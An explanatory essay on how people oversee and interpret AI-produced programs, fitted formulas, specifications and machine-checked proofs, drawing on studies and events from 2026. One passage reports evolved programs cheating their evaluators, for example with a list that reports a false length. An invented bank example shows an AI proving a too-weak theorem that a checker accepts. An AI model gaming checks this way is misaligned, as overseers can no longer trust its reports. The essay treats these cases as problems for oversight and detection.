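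Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchEVO*, don't accept that the result is interpretable and call AlphaEvolve's scheduling work a "black-box" improvement. They were promoting a rival system and did not analyse the function, so this is weak evidence that engineers can't understand it. They also group it with a matrix multiplication method that AlphaEvolve found, but that method is a table of numerical coefficients, which is harder to follow than a short function. Still, the two sides may be using different standards of interpretability. An engineer may be able to explain each placement without knowing why the rule recovers 0.7% rather than 0.3%, because the amount depends on the mix of jobs and has to be measured.

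More organisations will soon have to make this judgement. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to a company post by product manager Anant Nawalgaria.

### What mathematicians did with evolved programs

In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), Geordie Williamson, a mathematician in Sydney, describes working backwards from a program that succeeded for no apparent reason. He and his colleagues wanted to find the largest hypercube, a cube with any number of dimensions, inside a network of all the possible orderings of n objects. Two orderings are connected in this network if swapping a single pair of objects turns one into the other.

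AlphaEvolve produced a program overnight that did much better than anything the team had found before. They had scored it on values of n from 10 to 50, and it seemed to produce large hypercubes for every n, but Williamson says "we didn't understand why". He calls the next stage "decompiling", the programmers' term for turning machine code back into something people can read, although this program was already in Python and so was readable in the ordinary sense.

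The decompiling took several days and gave the team a natural construction for a hypercube whose dimension grows like n log n. This is close to the best possible, because a hypercube of dimension d has 2^d corners, and there can't be more corners than orderings of the n objects. Ten objects, for example, have 3,628,800 orderings, which rules out any dimension above 21.

The expert work took several days, compared with one night for the search, but the team had to do it only once. Running the program for more values of n could never have covered every value. As with FunSearch's cap sets, misreading the code carried little risk.

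Most evolved programs never get this much attention. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. A single experiment could generate tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. If the best program from each experiment had 1,000 lines, those programs alone would contain 2.3 million lines to read.

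The mathematicians mostly judged progress from score graphs, the mathematical objects the programs produced, and pictures of those objects. Bäuerle and colleagues write that reviewing a program of over 1,000 lines to see how an experiment is going "is not efficient". Short AI-written summaries were vague but helped people decide which programs to examine more closely. Some participants then studied the code when they suspected it contained a new idea they could use elsewhere.

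The researchers work at Google DeepMind and built the interface they were studying. They did not compare these habits with careful reading. Some of the mathematicians rarely wrote code, so they had an extra reason to prefer pictures.

Programs often raised their scores without solving the problem, and one participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. In one case, a program defined a new kind of list that reported a false length. A programmer who saw that definition would spot the trick at once, but she would first have to find it among all the other code. It takes less work to have the evaluator copy the items into an ordinary list and count them, which also blocks the same trick in every later program. An AI reviewer caught many known tricks of this kind before the experiments began, but new ones kept appearing during the searches, and the mathematicians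 often had to stop an experiment, close the loophole and start again.

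## Formulas fitted by symbolic regression

Symbolic regression produces a single formula fitted to data, which is much shorter than most evolved programs. Ordinary regression finds only the numbers in a fixed form, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also searches for the form. A physicist could give such a program measurements of masses, distances and forces and hope to get back Newton's law of gravitation.

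The program stores each formula as an expression tree. The leaves hold variables and constants, and every other node holds an operation that acts on the branches below it. The tree for Newton's law of gravitation, F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ (r × r), has nine nodes: five leaves and four operations.

Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, describe the usual search method. The program starts with a population of random trees and picks some as parents. It swaps branches between them, makes random changes, keeps the trees that fit the data best, and repeats. They tested two variants. Operon retunes all the constants in a formula before judging it, so that it doesn't reject a good form because of poorly chosen constants. ITEA allows only sums of fairly simple terms, which narrows the search.

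A longer formula can nearly always fit the data slightly better, so some programs return a list of formulas. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for patterns in DNA and RNA and uses one such program, PySR. PySR returns the most accurate formula it found at each level of complexity, which it measures by counting each operation, variable and constant as a node. For gravity, the list might start with a constant, continue with a formula that uses only distance, and reach Newton's law at nine nodes. After that, extra nodes would barely reduce the error. The user can see how much each addition improves accuracy. SeqMaestro picks the formula on the list that best predicts data kept out of the search.

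### Reading an effect from a formula

Researchers offer symbolic regression as an interpretable alternative to neural networks because people can do algebra on the result. For example, the effect of distance on gravity is the partial derivative of the force with respect to r:

∂F/∂r = −2Gm₁m₂/r³ = −2F/r

If two objects 100 metres apart attract each other with a force of 10 newtons, moving them one metre further apart reduces the force by about 0.2 newtons. More generally, increasing the distance by 1% reduces the force by about 2%, for any masses and any starting distance.

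A neural network trained on the same measurements might predict the force just as well, and software could calculate its slope at any point. But someone would have to repeat this at many points to guess the general rule, and could not be sure that the rule held between those points.

### Reading a formula with an interaction

Formulas that come out of a search are often less convenient. Saveliev and colleagues used symbolic regression to approximate one output of AlphaGenome, a large neural network that predicts laboratory measurements from DNA. The output concerns RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. With shorter names for the variables, the formula is

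y = R/3.23 − T + exp(D + 1.07 − E) + 1.46

R is how often the pair CG occurs compared with how often it would by chance. T is how much richer the ends of the sequence are in A and T than the middle. D is the share of neighbouring letter pairs in the middle that are GC, CG, AT or TA. E is the number of certain four-letter patterns in the middle, divided by the number of letters.

The effects of R and T are easy to read from the formula. Raising R by 0.1 always raises the prediction by 0.031. The effect of D is harder to read, because D and E interact inside the exponential. If E is zero, raising D from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.37 to the prediction. With five of the patterns in 100 letters, it adds 0.36, and with 30 it adds 0.28. So whether the interaction matters depends on how common the patterns are. A random sequence of 100 letters would contain one or two, but these sequences come from parts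 of the genome that may regulate genes, so someone has to count the patterns in them to find out.

Saveliev and colleagues did the equivalent by calculating Shapley values for 2,000 of the training sequences. A Shapley value is one variable's contribution to the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, averaged over every order in which the variables could enter the model. If D and E interacted strongly, sequences with the same D would have widely different Shapley values for D. The plotted values instead formed a narrow band, so the interaction made little difference to these sequences. The researchers could read the exact form of the interaction from the formula, but they needed the data to find out that they could mostly ignore it.

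Someone who understood this formula exactly would also learn little about AlphaGenome, and would still have to test AlphaGenome itself to oversee it. The best compact model that Saveliev and colleagues found for this output explained 17% of its variation on new sequences. The compact models received only 256 letters of DNA, whereas AlphaGenome used 16,384. Even a model too complex to read explained only 20% with the same 256 letters.

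Readable formulas aren't always less accurate. In another task, the researchers predicted how much losing certain proteins changes the way cells edit their RNA. A formula with two variables explained 9.1% of the variation in new data. A neural network explained 3.6%, but the formula had somewhat more biological guidance because a language model had written its variables.

### Applying black-box methods to formulas

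Many methods for explaining neural networks change the inputs and record how the output responds. Aldeia and de França applied such methods to fitted formulas. For each of 100 physics equations from the Feynman benchmark, they trained ten kinds of model on 1,000 noise-free examples. Two were symbolic regression programs, Operon and ITEA, and the others included linear regression, decision trees and a neural network.

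They then ran eight explanation methods, which estimate how much each input matters. Because they knew the true equations, they could run each method on both the true equation and the fitted model and compare the direction and size of the effects. They also checked whether the explanations stayed stable when the inputs changed slightly.

Operon and ITEA made the most accurate predictions. The explanations of their individual predictions were also the closest to the truth with every explanation method except LIME, which fits a straight-line model to random points near the case being explained. One explanation method did worse than random numbers on a measure of robustness, and another was unstable on models built from decision trees, whose predictions jump in steps.

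One of the eight methods uses the partial derivative, as in the gravity example. For a typical fitted formula, calculating this derivative across a whole dataset took less than a second. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, took 12 seconds for Operon's formulas, 25 for ITEA's and 40 for the neural network. The formula saves computing time, but the saving is tiny compared with the cost of an hour of a specialist's time. More importantly, a computer can differentiate the formula exactly even if nobody reads it.

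People might want these methods partly because the formulas are long. The median formula had 50 nodes for Operon and 100 for ITEA, compared with nine for Newton's law. At least one program recovered the original exactly for about 42% of the equations, and both did for only 7%. A physicist could read an exact recovery like a textbook equation. When neither program recovers the original, the user gets an unfamiliar formula that approximates the law, and may well prefer to study it by experiment.

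The benchmark compared explanation methods and involved no human participants, so it doesn't show that people would fail to understand the longer formulas. It also relied on an answer key of true equations, which someone checking a formula for an unknown law wouldn't have.

### Accurate formulas that behave differently

Aldeia and de França added four harder problems that researchers often use as tests. One was

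1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴)

ITEA and Operon both predicted the true formula's values almost perfectly without finding the formula itself. Yet SHAP's explanations of ITEA's formulas tended to point the opposite way from its explanations of the true formula, with a similarity of −0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1. The derivatives of ITEA's formulas agreed fully with those of the true formula, so SHAP's approximations may partly explain the mismatch. For Operon's formulas, SHAP's explanations agreed fully with those of the true formula, and the derivatives agreed slightly less well, at 0.85. Aldeia and de França conclude that a model can pass its accuracy test and still not behave exactly like the true formula.

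The danger grows outside the range of the training data. In another of the four problems, the inputs ran from 0.05 to 6 in training but from −0.5 to 10 in the test. The true value never exceeds 2, but the typical error was 0.19 for Operon and 1.41 for ITEA. Measured by squared error, Operon, ITEA and the neural network all did worse than always guessing the average. Some of this error may have come from inputs inside the training range.

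Two formulas can fit the same measurements yet give very different predictions outside the measured range. For example, the force pulling a pendulum back is proportional to sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical. For swings of up to half a radian (about 29 degrees), θ − θ³/6 matches sin θ to within 0.06%, so slightly noisy measurements could not distinguish the two formulas. At 3 radians, when the pendulum is almost upside down, sin θ is 0.14 but θ − θ³/6 is −1.5, which gives a force in the wrong direction.

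A reader can see without collecting more data that the two formulas disagree at large angles, because the sine stays between −1 and 1 while the cubic term grows without limit. The physicist can't tell which formula is right by reading them, but can see that a single measurement at a large angle would be enough to decide.

Reading can also expose a bad formula within minutes. Aldeia and de França print one that ITEA reportedly fitted to data generated from 6.87 + 11cos(7.23x³), with four irrelevant variables included. The fitted formula is a constant plus nine cosine terms and uses all five variables, so someone who trusted it would look for effects that don't exist. But a cosine never exceeds 1, and adding up the coefficients by hand shows that the formula can never exceed 3.4, while the values it is supposed to match average about 7. A least-squares fit should at least get the average right,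 so the printed formula may belong to another of the test problems, whose average is 2.

### A score for how interpretable a formula is

Researchers often use a formula's length to measure how hard it is to understand. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tried to improve on this measure with an online survey, which drew 334 responses, mostly through university departments and social media. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas and rated their confidence in each answer.

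Half the questions asked for a formula's output, such as the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28 (about −41). The other half asked about general behaviour, such as whether a formula has a value for every x between −1 and 1.

The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, then fitted a simple model to predict the result as a percentage:

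score = 79.1 − 0.2 × length − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

A formula's length is its number of nodes. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots. They count as nested when one acts directly on the result of another.

Formulas of the same length can get quite different scores. Both x + y + z + w and sin(cos(x + y)) + z have seven nodes, but the first scores 76 and the second 64. According to the model, putting a cosine inside an existing sine lowers the score about as much as ten more additions would.

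Virgolin and colleagues then used the score in place of length in a symbolic regression program and tested both versions on 13 datasets. At the same balance between accuracy and simplicity, the formulas found with the new score were as accurate as those found with length, or significantly more accurate. The researchers call them "arguably more interpretable"; a second survey could have supported a stronger claim.

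The score is a rough guide. It explained about half the variation in the survey results, with an average error of 26%. The survey formulas were small trees, at most four levels deep, so applying the score to a 100-node formula from ITEA extrapolates far beyond them. The score also ignores what the variables mean. The AlphaGenome formula scores 69, not far below Newton's law at 75, but each of its four variables is itself a small program that a reader has to understand first.

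Multiplying accuracy by confidence creates a further problem for oversight. A formula scores 50% if half the readers get it wrong and all of them feel certain, but also if everyone is right and only 50% confident. In the first case errors go unnoticed, while in the second the readers will probably run some extra tests.

### Experiments with visible price formulas

Virgolin and colleagues asked about formulas in isolation. In practice, people also have to decide when to rely on one, which is what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied in their four experiments on apartment prices. They published their hypotheses before collecting the data. The smaller of their two models was

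price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The larger model used six more inputs than the smaller one, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices. In the first experiment, participants studied ten example apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

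The effect sizes below are calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes. They are in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants differed from one another. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's output much more accurately than the rest, by about 0.9 standard deviations. The advantage was about 1.0 in the second experiment, which repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten. But people who saw the eight-input formula were the least accurate, behind even those who saw only a black box, although everyone had the same ten examples.

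Understanding the small model better didn't lead people to follow it more closely. In each of the first two experiments, people with the small visible model and people with the large hidden one differed by only about 0.06 standard deviations in how far they strayed from their model's predictions on ordinary apartments. In the first experiment, people who saw the small formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, but this didn't affect their estimates, and the gap mostly disappeared in the second.

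The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway. Again, there was no significant difference between the small visible model and the large hidden one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no difference either.

To test whether people would notice a large pricing mistake, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The small model valued it at $1,516,000, mostly because of the bathrooms. People stayed closer to this inflated price when they could see the formula, as the table shows.

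| Experiment | People compared | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3. Own estimate first | 802 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. Warning about the odd layout | 403 | 0.00 (not significant) |

The effect in the first experiment was small, about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million, but it appeared again in the second experiment and in the group without a warning in the fourth. It was less clear for a more ordinary apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the small model priced at $1,190,000 and which had sold for $649,000. For this apartment, the planned comparisons found no significant difference between visible and hidden models, although a later analysis of people's pricing errors did. People without a model priced the apartment more accurately than people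 with one.

One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people priced each apartment while looking at their own guess of the model's output. Those who understood the small formula had guessed its output accurately, so they started from a number that was far too high. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the effect remained, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. That result fits better with information overload, which the researchers suspect.

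A pilot study suggests another way a visible formula can influence people's judgement. Participants who had seen the two-input formula gave first estimates for later apartments that were closer to the model's predictions, even though they had not yet seen those predictions. They had apparently learned the model's prices for bathrooms and floor space. This is good evidence that people can learn a short formula, but it also means their estimates were no longer an independent check on it.

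The participants received a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, with nothing extra for catching a mistake, so people with more at stake might do better. The researchers themselves noticed that the visible formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment, and used this to design the apartments that would make it fail. They write that this would have been harder with a black box.

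## Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

People can overlook a serious mistake in a price formula with only two inputs. A mathematical proof may run to hundreds of pages, and one wrong step can invalidate it. But a computer can do most of the checking if the author writes the proof in a formal language, in which every symbol has an exact meaning. AI systems now produce many such proofs, some millions of lines long.

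A proof checker is a program that reads these proofs. In Lean, a widely used one, the author writes a statement, such as "a + b = b + a for all whole numbers a and b", and then a proof. Lean translates the proof into very small steps. A core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

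Rice's theorem doesn't rule out machine-checked proofs, because the checker only has to confirm a proof the author has found, not decide whether the statement is true.

Nobody needs to read a machine-checked proof to trust it, but the checker can't confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Somebody has to read the statement and every definition it depends on to know what the proof establishes.

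### A true theorem with a wrong definition

Suppose a bank asks an AI to write its account software and to prove that no customer can ever be overdrawn. In this invented example, the AI returns the software with the following Lean code:

```
def balance (deposits withdrawals : Nat) : Nat :=
  deposits - withdrawals

theorem never_overdrawn (deposits withdrawals : Nat) :
    balance deposits withdrawals ≥ 0 :=
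  Nat.zero_le _
```

The first two lines define the balance as deposits minus withdrawals, which looks right. The next two state that the balance is never below zero, and the last line is the proof, which Lean accepts.

The problem is `Nat`, which stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. These don't include negative numbers, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero, and 100 − 250 is 0. Under this definition, a customer who deposits $100 and withdraws $250 has a balance of zero, although the bank is missing $150. The theorem is true for any amounts, so it would hold even if the software let customers withdraw whatever they liked.

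If the definition used `Int`, which includes negative numbers, the same customer would have a balance of −150. The theorem would be false, so Lean would reject every attempt to prove it. The AI would have to prove something about the software itself, for example that it refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance.

Some mistakes in a formal statement are easier to catch than others because they make the statement impossible to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The faulty version also allows zero. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample, so nobody can prove it.

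People will therefore often notice that a statement is too strong when they try to prove it. But a mistake that makes the statement too weak, like the bank's, only makes the proof easier to find, and Lean does not warn about it.

### How well people read specifications

The bank's theorem is a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do. Robotics researchers often write specifications in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually", and many call them interpretable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence of this. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications. Three cited relevant social science research, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

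Siu and colleagues then ran their own test, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. Participants saw a starting position and a specification for blue's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

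The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which attaches a time window to each condition. G[0,20] means "at every moment from 0 to 20", and F[0,20] means "at least once from 0 to 20". An invented specification for this game might be:

F[0,20](at flag) and F[0,20](at home) and G[0,20](not touching red)

This seems to require blue to fetch the flag, come home and stay away from red. But if blue starts at home, the second condition is already met at time 0. Blue could walk to the flag and stay there, which satisfies the specification without winning. A correct version would put one condition inside the other:

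F[0,10](at flag and F[0,10](at home)) and G[0,20](not touching red)

The inner window now starts when blue reaches the flag, so blue has to come home afterwards.

The 62 participants included members of the public and researchers in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Each answered 30 questions and earned more for correct answers. On average they got 45% right, compared with 33% for guessing at random among the three answers. But half of the specifications in the question pool were valid, so someone who approved every specification without reading it would have scored about 50%.

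Participants tended to approve specifications. They usually judged valid ones correctly but usually misjudged those that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Some of the wrong answers may have been "no plan is possible", which would at least have stopped the robot. Still, a reviewer with this bias adds little protection, because review is supposed to catch bad specifications.

Participants were almost exactly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, with a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, so their confidence did not help in spotting errors. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better on the questions but were especially prone to overconfidence. In the price experiments, too, the people who understood the model best were no better than others at catching its worst mistake.

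Siu and colleagues presented some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English translations, and others as decision trees. Contrary to their expectation, the format made no significant difference. Neither did the length of the specification, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols. With 62 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit. But the result fits the example above, where the mistake is as hard to spot in the English words "at some time the robot is at home" as it is in the symbols.

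The study provides limited evidence about professionals, because only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods and everyone worked without software. An engineer could use software to generate a few plans that satisfy the specification and watch them play out. If one ended with blue standing at the flag, anyone who knew the rules of the game would see the problem. This kind of black-box experiment on a specification may often take less effort and be more reliable than rereading the formula.

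Trained readers have done better in some earlier studies. Siu and colleagues recount one by Bollin and others, in which students on a specification course correctly recognised 89% of the symbols in a language called Z, but scored 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations. In other studies, by Vinter and others, computer scientists trained in Z sometimes reverted to habits from everyday language. Their years of experience predicted their accuracy better than their type of training did.

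Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make in linear temporal logic, a related language without time windows. They began the study after two of them attended a talk by a roboticist whose short introduction to the logic contained an error. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although many listeners knew some of the logic.

Over two years, they surveyed three classes of students and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. The questions involved translating formulas into English, translating English into formulas, and judging whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. In the last round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped distinguish slips from misunderstandings.

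The researchers made errors similar to the students'. One source of confusion was the operator "until". In English, "the light stays red until someone presses the button" can be true even if no one ever presses it, but in the logic, the formula "red until pressed" is then false. The English sentence also suggests that the light changes after the press, but the formula can be true even if the light stays red.

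Greenman and colleagues found the most errors when people turned English into logic, and Siu and colleagues note that participants tended to do well when they turned logic into English. This is more encouraging about people's ability to read formal logic than the capture-the-flag results, though the tasks were different. Paraphrasing a short formula requires understanding it, but deciding whether a specification guarantees a win also requires thinking of every plan it permits, including ones its author didn't foresee.

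### How much of a Lean proof people must read

Mathematicians who read Lean statements usually know the subject well, and they can often compare the statement with the theorem in ordinary mathematical language. According to Xena's post, this comparison is typically easy for a Lean expert. The difficulty is that the statement may depend on a long chain of definitions. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains many definitions that experts have checked, but anything missing from it requires new code that somebody has to read.

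The amount of reading varies widely:

| Theorem | Lean code in the project | Code needed to understand the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | A line or two, plus standard definitions |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | Statement only, with no proof | More than 10,000 lines |

The second project, which formalized the classification of finite simple groups, shows how much work the checker can save. The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles, totalling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom, an AI company, produced a Lean version in 24 days, using dozens of AI agents at a time.

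If a specialist could check 100 lines an hour (an invented rate), reading the whole project would take more than 200 working years. Reading only the 5,600 lines of definitions would take 56 hours and cost $5,600 at the $100 hourly wage used earlier. Someone has to read the definitions only once, and then everyone can rely on that reading.

Yet when the Xena post was published in November 2026, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional entries in the classification. He thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom had proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. The proof is therefore good evidence against mistakes that leave groups out, but a definition loose enough to let in too many groups would make the theorem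 easier to prove, as the wrong definition did for the bank.

A paper's Lean code may prove something other than its main result. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model. According to Xena, about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases, or about one in eight, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

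Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that a handful of the Lean statements had other, smaller technical problems that were easy to fix. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told the magazine that no automatic method can establish whether a Lean statement matches the original, and that "it needs human experts to read the Lean code".

Running the checker can also require safety precautions and powerful hardware. Xena's post is a reviewer's account of examining Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. He isolated the code in a sandbox because AI-written code could in principle delete his files. His computer then ran out of memory, and he could run the check only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

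The checker can also have faults. Lean has had a soundness bug, a mistake that could allow it to accept a proof of something false. But every Lean proof goes through the same kernel, so carefully inspecting that one program benefits all of them.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Three of the AI proofs from autumn 2026 show this division of labour on famous problems. One concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which every rule links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. The conjecture says that, when the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some solution satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where no solution satisfies more than a few. Roughly, this means that a fast method for distinguishing them would also give fast methods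 for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

On October 6, OpenAI released a proof with a Lean certificate, the code that lets Lean check it. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs in the release had yet been understood by any human. He also published text messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture and had started reading the paper that night.

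Moshkovitz found that many of the paper's citations are irrelevant or confusing, and that it cites earlier work without explaining why it applies, even where known impossibility results seem to prevent it from applying. She wrote that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". She had to ask an AI model, Astra, what the paper claims about the completeness and soundness of a key component, meaning how it behaves when the original puzzle is nearly solvable and when it is far from solvable. Astra assembled the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

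The certificate allows people to trust the proof, but understanding it still takes separate work. Once someone has confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expresses Khot's conjecture, other researchers can use the result without following the argument. Understanding the argument means being able to say why it works and where else it might work. Moshkovitz could already identify the central new idea, a strange recursive code with a test for noise. She also suspected that a more natural proof might exist, using a different code.

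Trust may be enough for overseeing a theorem, because a change in inputs can't make it fail the way it might with a bin-packing rule. Mathematicians want more than trust because they hope to use the ideas in other proofs.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

The Hirsch conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. In 1957, Warren Hirsch suggested that a path of at most n − d edges connects any two corners of a polytope, where n is the number of flat sides and d the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so the limit is three edges, which is exactly the distance between its opposite corners.

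Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a shape whose longest route is 5% over the limit. Researchers then asked whether the longest route is at least bounded by some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that it is not. The paper is 57 pages long (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*).

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts wrote within days that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. She is a specialist in this area, so the certificate saved her a long and difficult read. Someone still has to check the Lean statement, but its main ideas (sides, corners, edges and the length of a route) are much simpler than the objects in the Hodge conjecture.

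Testing could not have replaced the proof. Huiberts reports that, according to an AI model she asked, the smallest shape in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Writing that number down would take ten billion billion digits, so nobody could build an example on a computer and measure its longest route.

She spent most of her discussion on what the theorem means. Engineers use the simplex method to solve linear programs, such as finding the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a set of limits. The textbook version moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope. The new theorem shows that no version that moves only in this way can guarantee a solution in a polynomial number of steps.

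But real software uses many tricks, including changing the limits very slightly, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already shown that simplex methods with this kind of change run in polynomial time. She concludes that the theorem has limited practical relevance. A manager who had heard only that "the simplex method can't be fast" might have replaced good software for no reason. Huiberts knew the field, so she could prevent that mistake by reading the theorem's statement, without studying the proof.

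The machine check was finished when the paper came out, but other specialists wanted to understand the argument and were only beginning to do so. Four days after the release, Kalai (2026), who had organised a public collaboration on the problem in 2010, wrote in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that experts were discussing the argument by email and that Jesus De Loera was planning an online seminar.

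### Four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory

The statement was much harder to check for quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. OpenAI announced a proof in the last week of October 2026, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts.

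Before releasing its material on the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory, OpenAI had five physicists and mathematicians review it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they explain that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed is Yang–Mills theory. Such a gap could arise if a theorem stated only that some quantum theory exists in four dimensions and satisfies certain general axioms. Physicists have long known how to construct a theory of particles that never affect one another, and this would satisfy the usual axioms. The theorem could therefore be true without establishing anything about the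 strong force.

The committee devised stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The bank could similarly ask the AI to prove that the balance plus the withdrawals always equals the deposits. With the faulty definition, depositing $100 and withdrawing $250 gives 0 + 250 on one side and 100 on the other, so no proof exists. The AI's failure to produce one would expose the faulty definition even if nobody had noticed the word `Nat`. The test's designer must know what a correct definition should imply, but the checker can verify whether a proof establishes it.

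The committee worked quickly for a problem of this size. On November 3, Douglas and colleagues were still checking that the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They wanted to release the Lean version before the informal proof, which is 1,147 pages long according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). Lausson later reported that the first release came on November 10, about two weeks after the announcement. On November 25, the committee described its findings and released all the remaining material, marking each item as unassessed.

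Two weeks is a lot of time for five leading specialists to spend, but a line-by-line check of more than a thousand pages would surely have taken longer. The committee also noticed that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on. Lean can't test for this, so finding it requires someone who knows the literature and reads the argument.

Many mathematicians objected to the wait. The committee replied that its experience supported a short, fixed delay, so that a result can be released with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But the committee said that the physics community should decide on such a policy, and that it would not delay any results in the meantime.

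### Proofs that people have to read line by line

More than half of the papers in OpenAI's October release had no Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Without Lean code, a reader who wants to rely on a paper's main theorem has to follow the whole argument, since a mistake on any page could invalidate it.

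OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers within days because of a misplaced minus sign. None of them had Lean code. A proof checker would have exposed the mistake, because the steps after it would not have followed from the steps before. A human reader can also spot a wrong sign, but may have to check hundreds of correct ones first.

Reading may not give a clear answer either. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that he could not point to a specific flaw in several papers in his area because they were too vague to judge. He said they looked far from being proofs that a person could verify. Other papers seem correct but hard to follow. Chaim Goodman-Strauss, of the Museum of Mathematics, found novel ideas in a paper about a three-dimensional tile but called it "unnecessarily difficult to read".

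If a specialist needed one week for each of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, reading them all would take about eight years of full-time work. The one-week figure is invented, and a difficult paper could take far longer. OpenAI avoided this work by publishing first and left it to other people. One topologist complained to Quanta that "we simply don't have the resources to correct the record".

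Careful reading can be well worth the effort for a single important result. In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long conjectured that points arranged in a square grid were essentially the best choice, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of better arrangements.

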